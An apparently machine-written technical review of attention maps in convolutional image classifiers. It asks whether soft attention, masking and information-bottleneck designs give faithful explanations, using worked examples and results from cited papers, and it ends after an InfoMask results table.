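# Convolutional networks with attention restricted to image regions, and whether their attention maps explain their predictions

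## Attention maps, local explanations and the argument that connects them

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category, such as a bird species or a type of tumour. A convolutional neural network does this by passing small learned filters over the picture, layer after layer, to produce a compact description, from which it computes a score for every category. Some of these networks are designed so that only part of the picture, or only a limited amount of information from it, reaches the step that computes the scores. Each prediction comes with a map of what reached that step, and researchers often offer the map as an explanation of the prediction.

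### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three. The network slides it across the picture, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern, for example an edge at a certain angle. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, called a feature map. A layer has many filters, and the next layer takes all their feature maps as input. The network also shrinks the grids along the way by keeping one number for each small block of values.

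The convolutional layers output a coarse grid with a feature vector, a long list of numbers, at each location. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) mostly uses final grids of 14 by 14 locations with 1,024 feature maps, so a photograph becomes 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Each location corresponds to a patch of the image, but its vector can depend on much more than that patch. The input pixels that can affect a unit make up its receptive field, which grows with depth.

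The network now has to turn 196 vectors into one verdict. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at location $(x,y)$. Global pooling collapses each map into a single number by adding up (or averaging) its values over all locations:

$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of these numbers, $S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$, where $w_k^c$ is a learned weight for how strongly feature $k$ counts towards class $c$. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each $\exp(S_c)$ by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Training adjusts the filters and weights together until the correct class tends to get a high probability. It doesn't require labels for where the object is in the image.

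### Adding an attention map

Pooling of this kind gives every location the same say. An attention map replaces the equal shares with a grid of weights that the network computes afresh for each picture. Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Pay Attention*, built a version that shows the mechanism plainly. Their network first computes a global vector $g$ that summarises the whole picture. It then gives each local feature vector $\ell_i$ a compatibility score $c_i$ according to how well it matches $g$, either as the dot product of the two vectors or by applying a learned weight vector to their sum. A softmax converts the scores into attention weights, and the weights produce a new summary:

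$$a_i = \frac{\exp(c_i)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j)}, \qquad g_a = \sum_i a_i\,\ell_i$$

The classifier receives $g_a$ instead of $g$. Since the weights are positive and add up to one, a location can gain weight only if others lose it. With 196 locations, equal weights would be about 0.005 each, which is ordinary averaging. If twenty locations over a bird have 90% of the total weight, they average 0.045 each and the remaining 176 average about 0.0006.

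Jetley and colleagues wanted accuracy and better generalisation at least as much as insight. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, adding one attention layer reduced the error of a standard network from 30.62% to 23.70%. The modified network also had two extra convolutional layers, so attention may not account for all of the improvement.

Their map uses soft attention, in which the weights are continuous and a location with a low weight still contributes a little. Hard attention keeps or discards each location entirely. It is more difficult to train because the usual gradient-based methods need outputs that change smoothly, and a yes-or-no choice changes abruptly.

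It also matters where in the network the map acts. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, distinguish late masking, which removes locations from the deep feature grid after the convolutional layers have mixed information across the picture, from early masking, which removes regions of the picture before those layers run. With $x$ for the picture, $m$ for a mask of ones and zeros, $m'$ for the same mask shrunk to the size of the feature grid, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry:

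$$\text{late: } \text{head}(\text{backbone}(x)\odot m') \qquad \text{early: } \text{head}(\text{backbone}(x\odot m))$$

The backbone is the stack of convolutional layers and the head is the final classifier. Early masking needs something to choose the region beforehand, so a model that learns its own early mask has a selector that picks the region and a predictor that classifies from it.

### Two meanings of "local"

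The literature on these maps uses "local" in two unrelated senses. In one, a local explanation accounts for a single prediction, such as why a photograph got its label. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, contrast these with global explanations, which describe the model's behaviour in general. The other sense applies to features and concerns how much of the image they depend on. Jetley and colleagues call features local when their receptive fields cover a connected part of the image and global when they cover all of it.

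An explanation can be local because it concerns a single prediction or because it concerns a small part of the image, and either can occur without the other. A heatmap for one photograph is local in the first sense even if it lights up the entire frame and every vector behind it has the whole picture as its receptive field. The tables that Hinns and Martens compile are local only in the second sense. They pool many heatmaps to estimate how much a named segment, such as the eyes of Chihuahuas, influences a classifier across a set of images. A map that explains one prediction and marks one region can seem local in both senses, even though nobody has yet checked that the features at that region describe only that region. From here on, "local explanation" has only the first sense, and "locality" refers to the second.

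### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that a good explanation might have. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. This is a position paper about language models, but its definitions also apply to images.

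Suppose a network labels a photograph "albatross" because of the sea in the background, but its attention map traces the outline of the bird. The map is plausible because it highlights what a person would look at, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't show what led to the label.

Birds are a realistic case, since *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) reports that models use twigs and branches as cues for them, and water and coasts as cues for ships. In 2023, Aniraj and colleagues came close to building the albatross example. They trained a separate network to outline the bird in photographs of 200 species, and used the outline as a late mask in ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional classifier, which they then fine-tuned. It classified 88.76% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 78.42% on a test set with the same species pasted onto other backgrounds.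 A person shown the mask would have concluded that the background played no part, but the ten-point fall suggests that it did. Some of the fall may come from the outlines, which fitted the birds a little less well in the pasted pictures. Yet when the same outlining network supplied an early mask, accuracy fell only from 90.31% to 87.01%.

A faithful map shows what the model relies on, even when that is irrelevant to the task. If the model identifies the albatross by the sea around it, a faithful map would mark the sea, and a viewer might think the map was wrong. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reports that a heatmap can highlight a lesion even though altering that region barely changes the prediction. It adds that a faithful heatmap can be clinically useless because the model relies on something unrelated to the disease.

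The confusion does the most harm when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with the model's explanation, and they suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also reject asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, since people who could tell would not need the explanation. Comparing an attention map with regions that people have marked has the same problem. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists resemblance to human highlights among the usual measures of plausibility. High overlap between a map and the bird in an image is therefore evidence about where the map points, but experiments on the model are needed to learn what it used to make its prediction.

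### Maps computed after training

Most heatmaps that people meet in practice are post-hoc explanations: a separate procedure computes them for a finished model. Two of these procedures recur throughout the subject. Class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, starts from the pooled network described above and changes the order of the two sums in the class score:

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

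The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. Its entries add up exactly to the score for class $c$, so each entry is the contribution of one grid location. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap for class $c$. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the rounded top, and the map for "palace" marked the flat part below.

CAM works only on networks in which pooling and a single layer of weights come directly before the softmax. To meet that condition, Zhou and colleagues removed layers from existing networks and retrained the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

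Grad-CAM removes the condition. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the weights $w_k^c$, which many networks do not have, with gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the class score $y^c$ would change if one entry $A_{ij}^k$ of a feature map changed slightly. Grad-CAM averages these rates over all $Z$ locations of a feature map to get one weight per map, then combines the maps and sets negative values to zero:

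$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

On the kind of network that CAM requires, the method reduces to CAM. It can be applied to other networks without changing them, so VGG-16 kept its error rate of 30.38% on a large set of photographs, while the version rebuilt for CAM had an error rate of 33.40%.

Grad-CAM's averaging gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, even if the network treated that feature differently in different places. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) includes an image for which Grad-CAM suggests that the label "potted plant" came from the plant alone, while HiResCAM, a variant that skips the averaging, shows that other parts of the image also contributed. The paper proves that HiResCAM marks the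 locations that a convolutional network used if the network ends in one fully connected layer, and that Grad-CAM has no such guarantee.

Training a network to produce tidier heatmaps does not establish that they explain its predictions either. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-scan classifier so that its Grad-CAM maps would stay consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The hottest point of the map then fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. Three tests of faithfulness altered the image and measured how the prediction changed. One favoured the new model, one favoured the old, and one found no difference. The study covers a single dataset and a single random seed, so it cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that localization can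 improve without a consistent gain in faithfulness.

### The argument for built-in maps

A Grad-CAM map has no effect on the prediction it accompanies. Delete it and the label stays the same. The weights in an attention network are different, because the classifier works from what they let through, and changing them changes its input. Hence the hope that a built-in map is faithful by construction. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, express it when they propose binary masks to ensure that only the selected regions influence the prediction. Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

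1. Exclusion: what the map leaves out had no influence on the classifier.
2. Locality: what the map keeps at a location describes that location.
3. Neutral selection: the choice of region does not itself tell the classifier the class.
4. Use: the classifier relied on what it was given.

If all four hold, the map shows what the prediction depended on. The first three together imply that nothing except the content of the marked region affected the prediction, and the fourth implies that this content did affect it.

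People usually have the exclusion premise in mind. If it doesn't hold, the sea outside the marked region can still add to the albatross score, and a viewer has no way of knowing.

Locality is necessary because a map often lies on the feature grid, but people read it as if it lay on the photograph. A late mask can delete every background vector, which satisfies exclusion for the head, while the remaining vectors on the bird still carry information about the water around it. The problem can also arise inside the object. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has learned from bird photographs that certain beak colours go with certain leg colours. The features at the beak may then encode the legs, and a map that correctly marks the beak misleads the reader about the evidence. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk,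 Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) defines an attribution as region-faithful if the evidence it credits to a region comes from that region alone. Both papers deal with vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches that exchange information, but the definition applies equally to a convolutional grid.

Neutral selection guards against a less obvious route, the shape of the mask. The selector usually has access to the whole image, so it can compute the answer and encode it in that shape. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) constructs such a case with handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and four solid rectangles added to each image. The trained masks often kept rectangles and avoided the digit altogether, yet the classifier still reached about 99% accuracy because the choice of visible rectangles encoded the digit. This did not require any digit pixel to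 pass the mask, and the features at each rectangle could still describe that rectangle accurately. A reader of the map would nevertheless conclude that the model recognises digits by looking at rectangles. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) adopts both exclusion and neutral selection as design goals for a masking method, so that the output depends on neither the hidden part of the image nor the mask.

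The argument also needs the premise of use, because a map that always keeps the entire picture satisfies the first three premises and explains nothing. It leaves nothing out, its one region trivially describes itself, and a choice that never varies cannot encode a class. A less extreme map might keep the whole albatross when the bill alone decided the label. Even a tight region does not show which of its properties counted. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a classifier that scores image patches, and concedes that its maps show where the decision was made but not which features the model used. If a map highlights a wing, the model could have relied on the wing's colour, pattern or outline.

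Building a map into the model does not by itself establish any of the four premises. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified by the same standards as post-hoc methods. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since strict tests will find a counterexample to almost any explanation. Each premise can likewise hold to a degree, for one architecture and not another, or for only some images.

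## Soft attention: weights that reduce a region's influence without removing it

The exclusion premise requires that whatever an attention map leaves out had no influence on the classifier. The networks of Jetley and colleagues do not satisfy it, even though they classify a picture only from weighted sums of local features. Their softmax weights are never exactly zero, so even the darkest location on the map contributes, by an amount that depends on its feature vector.

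### From global query to weighted sum

Jetley and colleagues started from VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and postponed two of the steps that shrink the grids to give the attention maps finer resolution. They attached attention to one, two or all three of layers 7, 10 and 13. Each layer with attention has its own map and weighted sum, and the classifier receives the sums, usually joined into one long vector.

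The global vector $g$ is only a query: the network compares the local vectors with it, so it can affect the prediction only through the weights. In the version that scores each location with a learned vector $u$, it doesn't even do that, because the score splits in two:

$$c_i = u\cdot(\ell_i + g) = u\cdot \ell_i + u\cdot g$$

The softmax cancels the term $u\cdot g$ because it is the same at every location. Jetley and colleagues saw the effect of this when they combined the local vectors of a cluttered photograph with the global vector of a clearer photograph of the same kind of object. The map shifted towards the object when the network scored by dot product with $g$, but it didn't change in the version with $u$. They noted that the global features were much smaller than the local ones, but the cancellation would happen at any size. They used the version with $u$ for most of their experiments.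 Its weights come from comparing each location with a fixed vector, which they interpret as a general notion of what an object looks like.

The accuracy results were good for 2018. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the error fell from 7.77% to 5.23%, and on a dataset of 200 bird species it fell from 34.64% to 26.80%. But the same mechanism made a 164-layer ResNet, a network with shortcuts between layers, slightly less accurate on both CIFAR datasets.

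### Contribution is weight times evidence

Take the simplest case, with attention at a single layer. If $w_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for class $c$ and $b_c$ a constant, the class score is

$$S_c = b_c + w_c\cdot\sum_i a_i\,\ell_i = b_c + \sum_i a_i\,e_i^c, \qquad e_i^c = w_c\cdot \ell_i$$

Here $e_i^c$ is the evidence for class $c$ at location $i$, and the location contributes $a_i e_i^c$, its weight times its evidence. The attention map shows only $a_i$. Class activation mapping instead shows the evidence, in a network that gives every location the same weight.

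Suppose a picture has two locations, a bird with a weight of 0.95 and a patch of sea with a weight of 0.05. If the bird's evidence for "albatross" is 1 and the sea's is 30, they contribute 0.95 and 1.5. The sea supplies 61% of the total of 2.45, even though the map shows it as almost black and the bird as bright. The sea can also decide the label. If the score for "gull" stays at 1.2 and we ignore the constants, removing the sea's contribution lowers "albatross" to 0.95, below "gull", while removing the bird's leaves it at 1.5, still the higher score.

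With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, a dim location outweighs a bright one only if its evidence is more than 19 times as strong. Those weights come from compatibility scores that differ by only 2.9, and the softmax places no limit on how strong the evidence can be. Dim locations can also outweigh bright ones collectively. In a grid of 196 locations where twenty over the bird share 90% of the weight, the other 176 together contribute more than the bird if their average evidence is over nine times as strong.

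Evidence can also be negative. If the bird's evidence were −1, the brightest spot on the map would count against "albatross". Because all classes share one set of weights, the map can't show which class a location supports.

Some current designs compute a separate weight for each location in each feature map, rather than one weight per location. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) replaces average pooling in a convolutional network with learned weights of this kind to reduce the influence of spurious features. Producing one heatmap from such a network requires merging hundreds of grids of weights, and the result no longer shows how strongly the network weighted any particular feature.

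### The same sum in pathology

The clearest evidence on this point comes from microscope slides of tissue. A slide can measure 40,000 by 40,000 pixels, so models cut it into patches, compute a feature vector for each patch and classify the attention-weighted sum of these vectors. The training data label each slide but not its patches, a setting known as multiple instance learning. The usual models encode each patch separately, so its vector can't contain information from elsewhere on the slide. Slides are therefore a cleaner test than photographs, because leakage between locations can't be the reason an attention map is misleading.

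*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) presented this kind of pooling and concluded that the weights could produce "a reliable heatmap". Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification*, expanded the slide's score as above and found that a patch's contribution depends on both its attention and its evidence. They proposed scoring each patch by the product of the two, whose sign shows whether the patch counts for or against the diagnosis. Bonnaffé, Hamdy and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond attention*, also object that attention maps don't show the direction of the evidence, and they combine attention with a separate prediction for each patch. According to *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025), patches with low attention can still contribute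 substantially because of non-linear steps in these networks. The derivation above shows that this can happen even without a non-linear step after the weighted sum.

Another remedy is to change the model. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) describes additive models, which multiply each patch's vector by its attention weight, classify each weighted vector separately and then combine the patch scores. The slide's score can therefore be split exactly into contributions from each patch.

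*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on artificial data where the right answer is known. In one task, each "slide" is a bag of handwritten digits, and its class depends on whether it contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. A standard attention model classified the bags almost perfectly, scoring 99.1 out of 100. Its attention weights were also fairly good at identifying the digits that supported the label (86.8). When the weights also had to identify the digits that counted against the label, the average over both kinds fell to 53.1. This test puts attention at a disadvantage because it treats a low weight as a sign of opposing evidence, when the digit may only be irrelevant.

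An additive model in the same experiment allows a fairer comparison, because its weights and patch scores come from the same trained network. On the combined measure, its weights scored 53.4 and its patch scores, which include the evidence, scored 76.8. But the patch scores varied a lot between the ten training runs, and for supporting digits alone the weights did better, at 82.1 against 76.4. Attention seems to indicate what supports a label reasonably well, but not what opposes it.

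### Masks that let everything through

A softmax can at least push a weight close to zero. Other designs multiply features by a mask that can't go that low. Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, split a convolutional network into a feature extractor and two branches. The attention branch works like class activation mapping: it computes one grid per class, predicts the class from these grids, and merges them into a single map $M$ with values between 0 and 1. The perception branch applies the map to the extracted features $g(x)$ and makes the final prediction. (This $g$ is a whole grid of features, unlike the query vector above.) They tried two ways to apply the map:

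$$g'(x) = M(x)\cdot g(x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad g'(x) = (1+M(x))\cdot g(x)$$

The second version multiplies features by one plus the mask, so a location with a mask value of zero keeps its features at full strength, a location with the maximum value has them doubled, and none are reduced. Fukui and colleagues chose this version as their default to keep features in the low regions from fading to zero. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an error of 24.14% without the map, 23.28% with plain multiplication and 22.82% with one plus the mask. The second version also did better at three of the four other depths tested. A background that looks black on such a map has passed through unchanged, though a person looking at the map would naturally conclude that the network had ignored it.

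If the features were summed directly, the bird and the sea from the earlier example would now have multipliers of 1.95 and 1.05, and the sea would contribute 31.5 compared with the bird's 1.95. But the network's perception branch applies more convolutional layers after the mask. These layers mix neighbouring locations and can amplify weak features, so the contributions no longer separate by location.

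In *Learning to ignore*, Laakom, Chumachenko and colleagues (2021) use a mask that marks what the network should suppress rather than what it should emphasize, because they expect irrelevant patterns, such as image borders, to be easier to learn than relevant ones. A function then converts high mask values into low multipliers. They tested the idea on two existing modules: Squeeze-and-Excitation, which weights entire feature maps (channels) and has no spatial map, and CBAM, which weights both channels and locations.

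Even this explicit suppression is often partial. One of their flipping functions multiplies a feature by $1-\alpha x$, where $x$ is the mask value, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ it never removes more than half of the feature. Another multiplies the feature by the sigmoid of $1/x$. A sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and because $x$ is below 1, this multiplier never falls below about 0.73. The table compares the multipliers, and its last column assumes that the network simply adds up the multiplied features.

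| Design | Multiplier | Range | How much stronger the evidence at a suppressed location must be to outweigh a fully attended one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukui and colleagues, plain mask | $M$ | 0 to 1 | no fixed limit |
| Fukui and colleagues, default | $1+M$ | 1 to 2 | at most 2 times |
| Laakom and colleagues, $\alpha=0.8$ | $1-0.8x$ | 0.2 to 1 | at most 5 times |
| Laakom and colleagues, $\alpha=0.5$ | $1-0.5x$ | 0.5 to 1 | at most 2 times |
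| Laakom and colleagues, inverse | $\text{sigmoid}(1/x)$ | 0.73 to 1 | at most 1.4 times |

The best CBAM results on the CIFAR datasets came from $\alpha$ values of 0.5 and 0.8, so these networks became more accurate without being able to remove anything completely. For example, the error of a ResNet on CIFAR-100 fell from 31.46% to 30.28%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the best CBAM variant improved on the original by only 0.07 percentage points.

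There is also reason to doubt that "ignoring" is a different mechanism. The third flipping function changes the sign of the mask's input just before the sigmoid. A standard Squeeze-and-Excitation module can do the same by learning its last layer of weights with the opposite sign, and starting weights are normally as likely to be negative as positive, so the two should perform alike. But on CIFAR-100, the average errors over three training runs were 30.95% for the flipped module, 32.80% for the standard one, and 32.50% for the version with $\alpha = 1$, which is also mathematically identical to the flipped module. Gaps this large between equivalent models suggest that chance or some implementation detail accounts for part of the reported gains.

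The pictures in the paper can't settle the matter, because they are Grad-CAM heatmaps of three images and don't show the learned masks.

### "Attention-augmented" networks widen the view

The name of another family invites confusion. Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Augmented Convolutional Networks*, use self-attention, which serves a different purpose from the maps discussed so far. Where a convolution draws only on a location's immediate neighbours, self-attention draws on the whole grid: it compares the location with every other one, turns the comparisons into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of features from everywhere. Bello and colleagues then join the result to the output of an ordinary convolution:

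$$\text{AAConv}(X) = \text{Concat}\big[\text{Conv}(X),\ \text{MHA}(X)\big]$$

MHA stands for multi-head attention, which here means eight sets of self-attention weights computed in parallel. The attention features supplement the convolutional features, which pass through unweighted, so the design doesn't restrict what the classifier receives. After a single such layer, every feature vector can depend on the entire image, which makes leakage between regions more likely. The layer also has no single attention map. On a 14 by 14 grid, each head computes a separate map for each of the 196 locations, or 38,416 weights per head.

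The aim was accuracy, and a 50-layer ResNet improved from 76.4% to 77.7% on ImageNet.

### Whether weights track importance

The algebra shows that weights and contributions can differ, but not how often they do. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2021) compared attention weights with importance scores for 10,000 test images, using a trained network with Squeeze-and-Excitation modules. The scores came from two post-hoc methods, FullGrad and SmoothFullGrad. For most images, the Kendall rank correlation between weights and scores was about 0.05, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. The weights therefore gave almost no indication of which features ranked as important.

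They also report much higher cosine similarities, above 0.7, but the cosine similarity of two lists of positive numbers can be high even if the lists are unrelated. For long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75. If the importance scores are positive, as the weights are, the rank correlation is more informative.

The study is limited as evidence about attention maps. Its weights apply to channels, so it doesn't test whether a spatial map marks the important places. It also compares the weights with two post-hoc methods that may themselves be unfaithful, so a low correlation could come from errors in those methods. The result is still consistent with the algebra, since even a perfect measure of contribution need not agree with the weights alone.

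Ye and colleagues then asked why attention improves accuracy if it doesn't select what is important. In a small network, the attention module increased accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.57% to 80.40%. Adding the weights to the features instead of multiplying them removed nearly all of the gain, leaving accuracy at 79.66%. Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images, raised accuracy by a similar amount without attention, to 80.34%, and combining the two added almost nothing. They conclude that multiplication makes the network's output change more smoothly between training examples, and that this is the source of the gain. The explanation is tentative because the differences are below one percentage point and the networks are tiny. Still, it weakens the common inference that a network whose accuracy improves with attention must have learned to focus on the right regions.

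### What good localisation is evidence for

Defenders of soft attention can point out that the weights are part of the training, unlike a post-hoc heatmap. If the network puts its weight in the wrong place, training should correct it. The derivative of the class score with respect to a compatibility score makes this precise:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial c_i} = a_i\Big(e_i^c - \sum_j a_j e_j^c\Big)$$

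Raising a location's attention score increases the class score if the location's evidence for the class is above the weighted average. In the example, the average is 2.45, the sea's evidence is 30 and the bird's is 1, so training on pictures like this one would shift weight from the bird to the sea. The map would then show more accurately which region the prediction depends on. Weights of 0.95 on the bird and 0.05 on the sea are therefore possible, but training tends not to preserve them.

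But this correction is proportional to $a_i$, so a weight that is already tiny barely changes, even if the evidence at its location is strong. The training signal also fades once the network gives the correct class a high probability, and the objective doesn't require the remaining weights to reach zero.

The maps also often locate objects well. Jetley and colleagues tested theirs on photographs of aeroplanes, cars and horses by turning each map into an outline and dividing the area it shared with the true outline by the total area the two covered. A network with attention at three layers, trained only on CIFAR-10 labels, scored 48%, 61% and 41%. A version of VGG built for class activation mapping scored 10%, 20% and 30%. Neither network was trained on outlines, so the attention maps must contain information about where objects are, which makes them useful for tasks such as rough segmentation.

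These scores are weaker evidence about what produced the label than they appear to be. To get an outline, Jetley and colleagues multiplied the maps of the last two attention layers, took the square root and applied a threshold. The classifier receives a separate summary from each layer, not the combined map, so a location that is bright in one map and dark in the other can be missing from the outline and still strongly affect the label. The outline also leaves out layer 7, whose summary reaches the classifier too. In their illustration of a mountaineering scene, the map from that layer falls mostly on the rocks around the central object. The threshold also removes the faintly weighted regions, which are the ones the exclusion premise concerns.

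Localisation and accuracy don't always go together either. The ResNet that became slightly less accurate with attention produced better outlines than the three-layer VGG in four of six comparisons.

*ReaMIL* (2026) describes this gap for slides, where the patches with high attention are not guaranteed to be enough for the correct prediction, and the rest may still carry information about it. Similar doubts about attention weights led to a long dispute among language model researchers. Showing $a_i e_i^c$ instead of $a_i$ would close part of the gap, but the product is exact only if a linear classifier directly follows the weighted sum, and in a deep convolutional network it may credit a location with information that came from other locations. Every location can also still influence the prediction. To get maps with fewer active regions, designers have to limit how much information the network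 can pass on.

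## Bottlenecks that limit how much of the image reaches the classifier

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, depends only on the probability a network gives the correct class. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* points out that this loss doesn't restrict how much irrelevant information the output retains. A network with enough capacity can therefore carry both the bird and the sea to its last layers, and its attention map can spread out without reducing accuracy. Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, encountered this problem at Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. When they added ordinary soft attention to a driving network, its map highlighted nearly everything in the scene that could matter. They then limited how much information the network could pass on, so that it could keep only part of it.

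### Paying for information

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek gave the idea its general form in *The information bottleneck method* (1999). Let $X$ be the picture, $Y$ its label and $Z$ the internal representation that the classifier works from. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The objective is

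$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

so the network earns credit for every bit about the label and pays $\beta$ for every bit about the picture.

Suppose a dataset contains photographs of four equally common species, each of which appears equally often in front of eight kinds of background. Specifying the species takes 2 bits, and specifying the background takes 3. A representation that keeps everything scores $2-5\beta$, one that keeps only the species scores $2-2\beta$, and one that keeps nothing scores 0. In ordinary training, $\beta=0$, so the first two tie and the objective doesn't favor dropping the background. With $\beta=0.1$, they score 1.5 and 1.8, so keeping only the species is better. Once $\beta$ exceeds 1, keeping nothing scores highest.

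The same option is best for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows that this is typical when the image determines the label, or nearly does. The best solutions for different values of $\beta$ then lie close to a single point, so raising $\beta$ doesn't gradually trade accuracy for compression.

$\beta$ is also hard to set in practice. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* applies the objective to masks over pixels. The mask opened completely if $\beta$ was too small and closed completely if it was too large. One fix was to adjust $\beta$ during training so that a term estimating the information stayed within a set range. The method then worked well on synthetic images, each containing a small handwritten digit that determined the label and one or three larger digits as distractors. The masks nearly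 always hid the larger digits, and in most runs the classifier reached 95% accuracy with two digits and 90% with four.

However, the objective favours whatever evidence identifies the class in the fewest bits, and that may be the background, such as the sea, rather than the object. If every species always appeared in front of its own plain backdrop, the backdrop would identify the species in 2 bits. A mask that kept the bird would need more, because it would also transmit the bird's pose and the light on its feathers.

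### Using noise to enforce the limit

Mutual information is hard to compute for a neural network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced the objective with a variational approximation, which swaps the unknown distributions for simpler ones that a network can handle. Their encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry of $Z$, and the classifier receives a random draw, $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With a fixed reference distribution $r(z)$, usually the standard normal, the information splits into two terms:

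$$I(Z;X) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big]$$

The subtracted term can't be negative, so the right-hand side is an upper bound on the information the network passes on. Training minimizes cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times this bound.

The penalty for a single entry is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. An entry with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a penalty of about 1.2 bits, while a more distinct and precise entry, with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1, has a penalty of about 9.1 bits. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every picture is pure noise, so its penalty is zero.

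That last case matters for the exclusion premise because a location whose entries carry exactly zero bits gives the classifier no information, whereas a location with a tiny softmax weight can still decide the label. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) use the same bound to explain the predictions of an already trained network, adding noise to its feature maps to find regions it can do without. In one photograph, the monkeys' faces supplied up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree close to zero. They point out that a zero-bit region isn't necessary for the prediction, but that the original network, which runs without the noise, may still use it. A network trained and run with the noise avoids that problem.

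### A noisy mask for chest X-rays

*InfoMask* (Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues, 2019) builds such a bottleneck into a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays. A few convolutional layers produce an attention map, which the network enlarges to the size of the X-ray. From this map, the network computes a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel and uses them to draw a random value. A sigmoid, a threshold and a cap at 1 turn these values into a mask that is exactly zero wherever the value falls below the threshold. The classifying layers use the masked grid, and the KL penalty discourages the network from sending much information through it.

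The training labels indicate only whether a patient has pneumonia. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues judged the masks by comparing them with boxes people had drawn around the diseased areas. They also trained two variants of the network, one with no penalty and one with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the mask's values instead of information.

| Model | Share of marked area inside the box | Share of the box left unmarked | Classification accuracy |
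|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, no penalty | 19% | 81% | 82.4% |
| Mask, L1 penalty | 11% | 99% | 81.7% |
| Mask, KL penalty (InfoMask) | 44% | 80% | 82.5% |
| Grad-CAM on a larger network | 34% | 71% | 84.0% |

The KL penalty more than doubled the share of the mask that fell on diseased tissue, without reducing accuracy. This is the best evidence here that penalizing information can change where a map falls, since the variant without a penalty has otherwise the same design. The L1 penalty only shrank the mask until it missed nearly all the diseased tissue.

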